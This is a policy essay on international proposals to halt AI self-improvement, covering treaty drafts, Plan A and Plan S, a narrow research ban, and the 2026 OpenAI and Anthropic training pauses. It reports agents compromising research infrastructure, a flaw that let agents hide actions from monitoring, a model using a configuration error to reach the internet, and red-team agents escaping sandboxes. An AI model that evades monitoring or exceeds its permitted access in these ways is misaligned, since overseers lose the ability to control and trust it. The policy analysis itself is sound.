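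The American government has tried to control technical knowledge before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The United States also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on encryption, but gave that up in 1996. AI research is harder to contain than weapons design, because millions of people already know the basics and a useful experiment may need only a few chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

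Automated research further weakens the argument that research can be monitored because few people do it. Interviews and employment records can show what 5,000 people are doing, but a company with capable AI researchers might need only a few people to direct thousands of agents on a banned topic. Inspectors would then have to know what the agents were working on.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their treaty would also sacrifice useful AI, end the United States' lead, put commercial and military secrets at risk and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. The halt would last until researchers had a track record of several years of solving AI safety problems, which could take decades. Anyone who thinks the risk is far below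 10 per cent, or that a few years would be enough, has much less reason to accept such a treaty.

Once training resumes, Plan A takes almost the opposite approach and relies on published algorithms and joint decisions about how to use them. Companies may still keep their models' weights secret. Governments also try to get most progress from larger training runs, which are easier to monitor than ideas.

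One reader objected that this does too little to stop someone from publishing an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. He wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether a developer's safety claims are sound. It is open to stricter rules if governments want them and can limit the harm.

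Secrecy would also create a problem between governments. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, as the reader proposed, both governments would learn of a breakthrough kept from the public. Either could then use it without the other knowing.

If research is published, whether the halt cuts the loop depends on which techniques countries jointly decide to ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A because countries would ban a technique only when a majority, weighted by bargaining power, considered it unsafe. Research would be visible, but whoever could apply the most pressure would decide the outcome. This is a serious weakness in a policy meant to control self-improvement, because the techniques that most improve AI researchers would also be among the most valuable, and powerful countries would have the most to gain by allowing them.

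### What may frozen researchers do?

The MIRI draft is unclear about whether its ban covers scaffolds. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that does not change a model's weights, such as prompting, and its article on research names improvements to training. But the commentary on that article says the ban should also cover better algorithms for inference. Negotiators would have to settle whether an agent may rewrite its own scaffold, since the definitions might allow it and the commentary might prohibit it.

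The draft permits inference largely because Scher and colleagues judged that the models existing in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by running. That judgement is harder to defend now, because METR estimates that, as of October 2026, AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do a substantial part of AI development, a halt must control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive monitoring.

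In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledges that harmless AI activity is hard to tell from dangerous activity. An agent that fixes a hospital's database and one that fixes an AI lab's training code may use a chip in almost the same way. To tell the two apart, an inspector would probably have to see what each agent was writing, which would mean reading the work of the AI company's customers. Some companies already scan requests for signs of biological weapons, but AI research is much broader and looks more like ordinary programming.

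Even a developer that controls its own systems can miss what its agents do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it relies on, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

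Limiting the number of copies is easier than checking what each copy does. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition could limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, so a laboratory could not keep adding large numbers of frozen AI researchers. Plan A lets the stock of chips grow, which is why Davidson fears a much faster intelligence explosion if the deal fails. Some supporters of a shutdown would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. The main argument against this is that a secret project that kept 100,000 chips would have a much larger advantage if everyone else had lost theirs.

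### Banning only self-improvement research

The narrowest of the four proposals starts from the idea that most uses of AI are safe. People could still use AI to write commercial software, prove theorems or study proteins, and companies could train specialised models for such work. Governments would ban only efforts to make general AI more capable, to automate AI research and to teach models the long-term strategic skills they would need to take power.

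The argument for this is that AI ability is uneven. A model is strongest in the subjects its developer collected data and built practice tasks for. The proposer guesses that if a developer spent a frontier model's whole budget on biology, the model might be 10 to 100 times better at biology and still poor at AI research. AI labs now spend heavily on automating their own research, so a ban could speed up other sciences for some years. AI companies would also still have a profitable business, so they would have less reason to break the rules than under a complete shutdown.

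If the ban worked, it would close more routes than a limit on training, because it would apply to scaffolds, small experiments and what existing models may work on. But it is the hardest of the four to enforce, as its proposer admits. Inspectors would have to examine the data and practice tasks in every large training run and check how companies used their models. A company could argue, perhaps sometimes correctly, that practice in machine-learning research also helps a model with biology.

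A model might also become better at AI research without its developer trying to break the law. The scaffold that AIDE² evolved on AI research tasks also helped with weather forecasting. If skills carry over in the other direction too, training a model to manage long software projects or laboratory experiments could improve its AI research. A limit on the size of training runs would make such accidental gains less dangerous, and governments could combine the two rules.

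### Stopping for longer or resuming under control

Plan S, like the MIRI draft, would ban work on better algorithms as well as frontier training. In the version the AI Futures Project prefers, governments would spend a shutdown of several years working out a safe way to continue, and then resume. Under Plan A, development would resume much earlier. The two countries would raise the permitted level of capability together from the early 2030s, stopping in the middle of the decade at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these systems would then work on making more advanced AI safe.

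Plan A therefore cuts the loop only during its first pause. Afterwards, better models again help produce better models, at a speed that governments try to control. Its supporters accept this because they doubt that a complete halt would last. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A long halt also gives secret projects more time.

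The AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within about ten years and lead to another race. It prefers Plan A if more capable AI would help with safety early in the deal and developers could control it. The same reasoning favours Plan S if the deal looks stable or if stronger AI would add more danger than help. Nobody can test either condition in advance. The choice between the plans therefore depends more on how long governments could keep the loop cut than on whether a halt can cut it.

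### What the laboratories paused in 2026

AI companies have already stopped some of their training, though not to prevent self-improvement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service where training tasks ran, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said in August that it needed the time to strengthen and test its research environments and to monitor more of what its models did.

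OpenAI's pause was narrow. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to gather evidence that it could safely go on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI wrote in September that the measure "did not halt all research". Most routes by which research could feed back to the AI researchers therefore stayed open, including small experiments and work on scaffolds.

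Anthropic's pause that summer was narrower still. The company stopped reinforcement learning for several weeks in the training environments it considered riskier, and it halted external tests of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its other training could continue.

OpenAI's second pause came much closer to cutting the loop. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. That went further than an inference-only halt in one respect, because a model without tools can do little research. But the pause applied only to the most capable models, so people and weaker models could continue to work.

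On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had ended that 11-day pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company now bars internet access during frontier training.

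Before OpenAI resumed its main training, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from some of the environments and reached the internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses. This is a small example of existing models making useful discoveries while a company's main training is stopped. Even a broad pause may therefore need an exception for AI agents that do security work, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used it for other research.

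None of these pauses lasted long enough to test the argument about the loop. If AI makes a laboratory's progress 1.6 times as fast, then a laboratory whose people kept working without AI for 11 days would lose about four days of discoveries. No existing index of AI capability could detect such a small loss. The effect of feedback would be even harder to detect, because a discovery can take months to pass through training and produce a better AI researcher. OpenAI's competitors could also keep training throughout.

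The pauses are better evidence about whether a halt is practical. OpenAI stopped particular kinds of training and use of its models, repaired its systems and started again within weeks. But it chose the limits and exceptions itself and decided when to resume. Under a treaty, a rival government would have to be able to check that the training had stopped.
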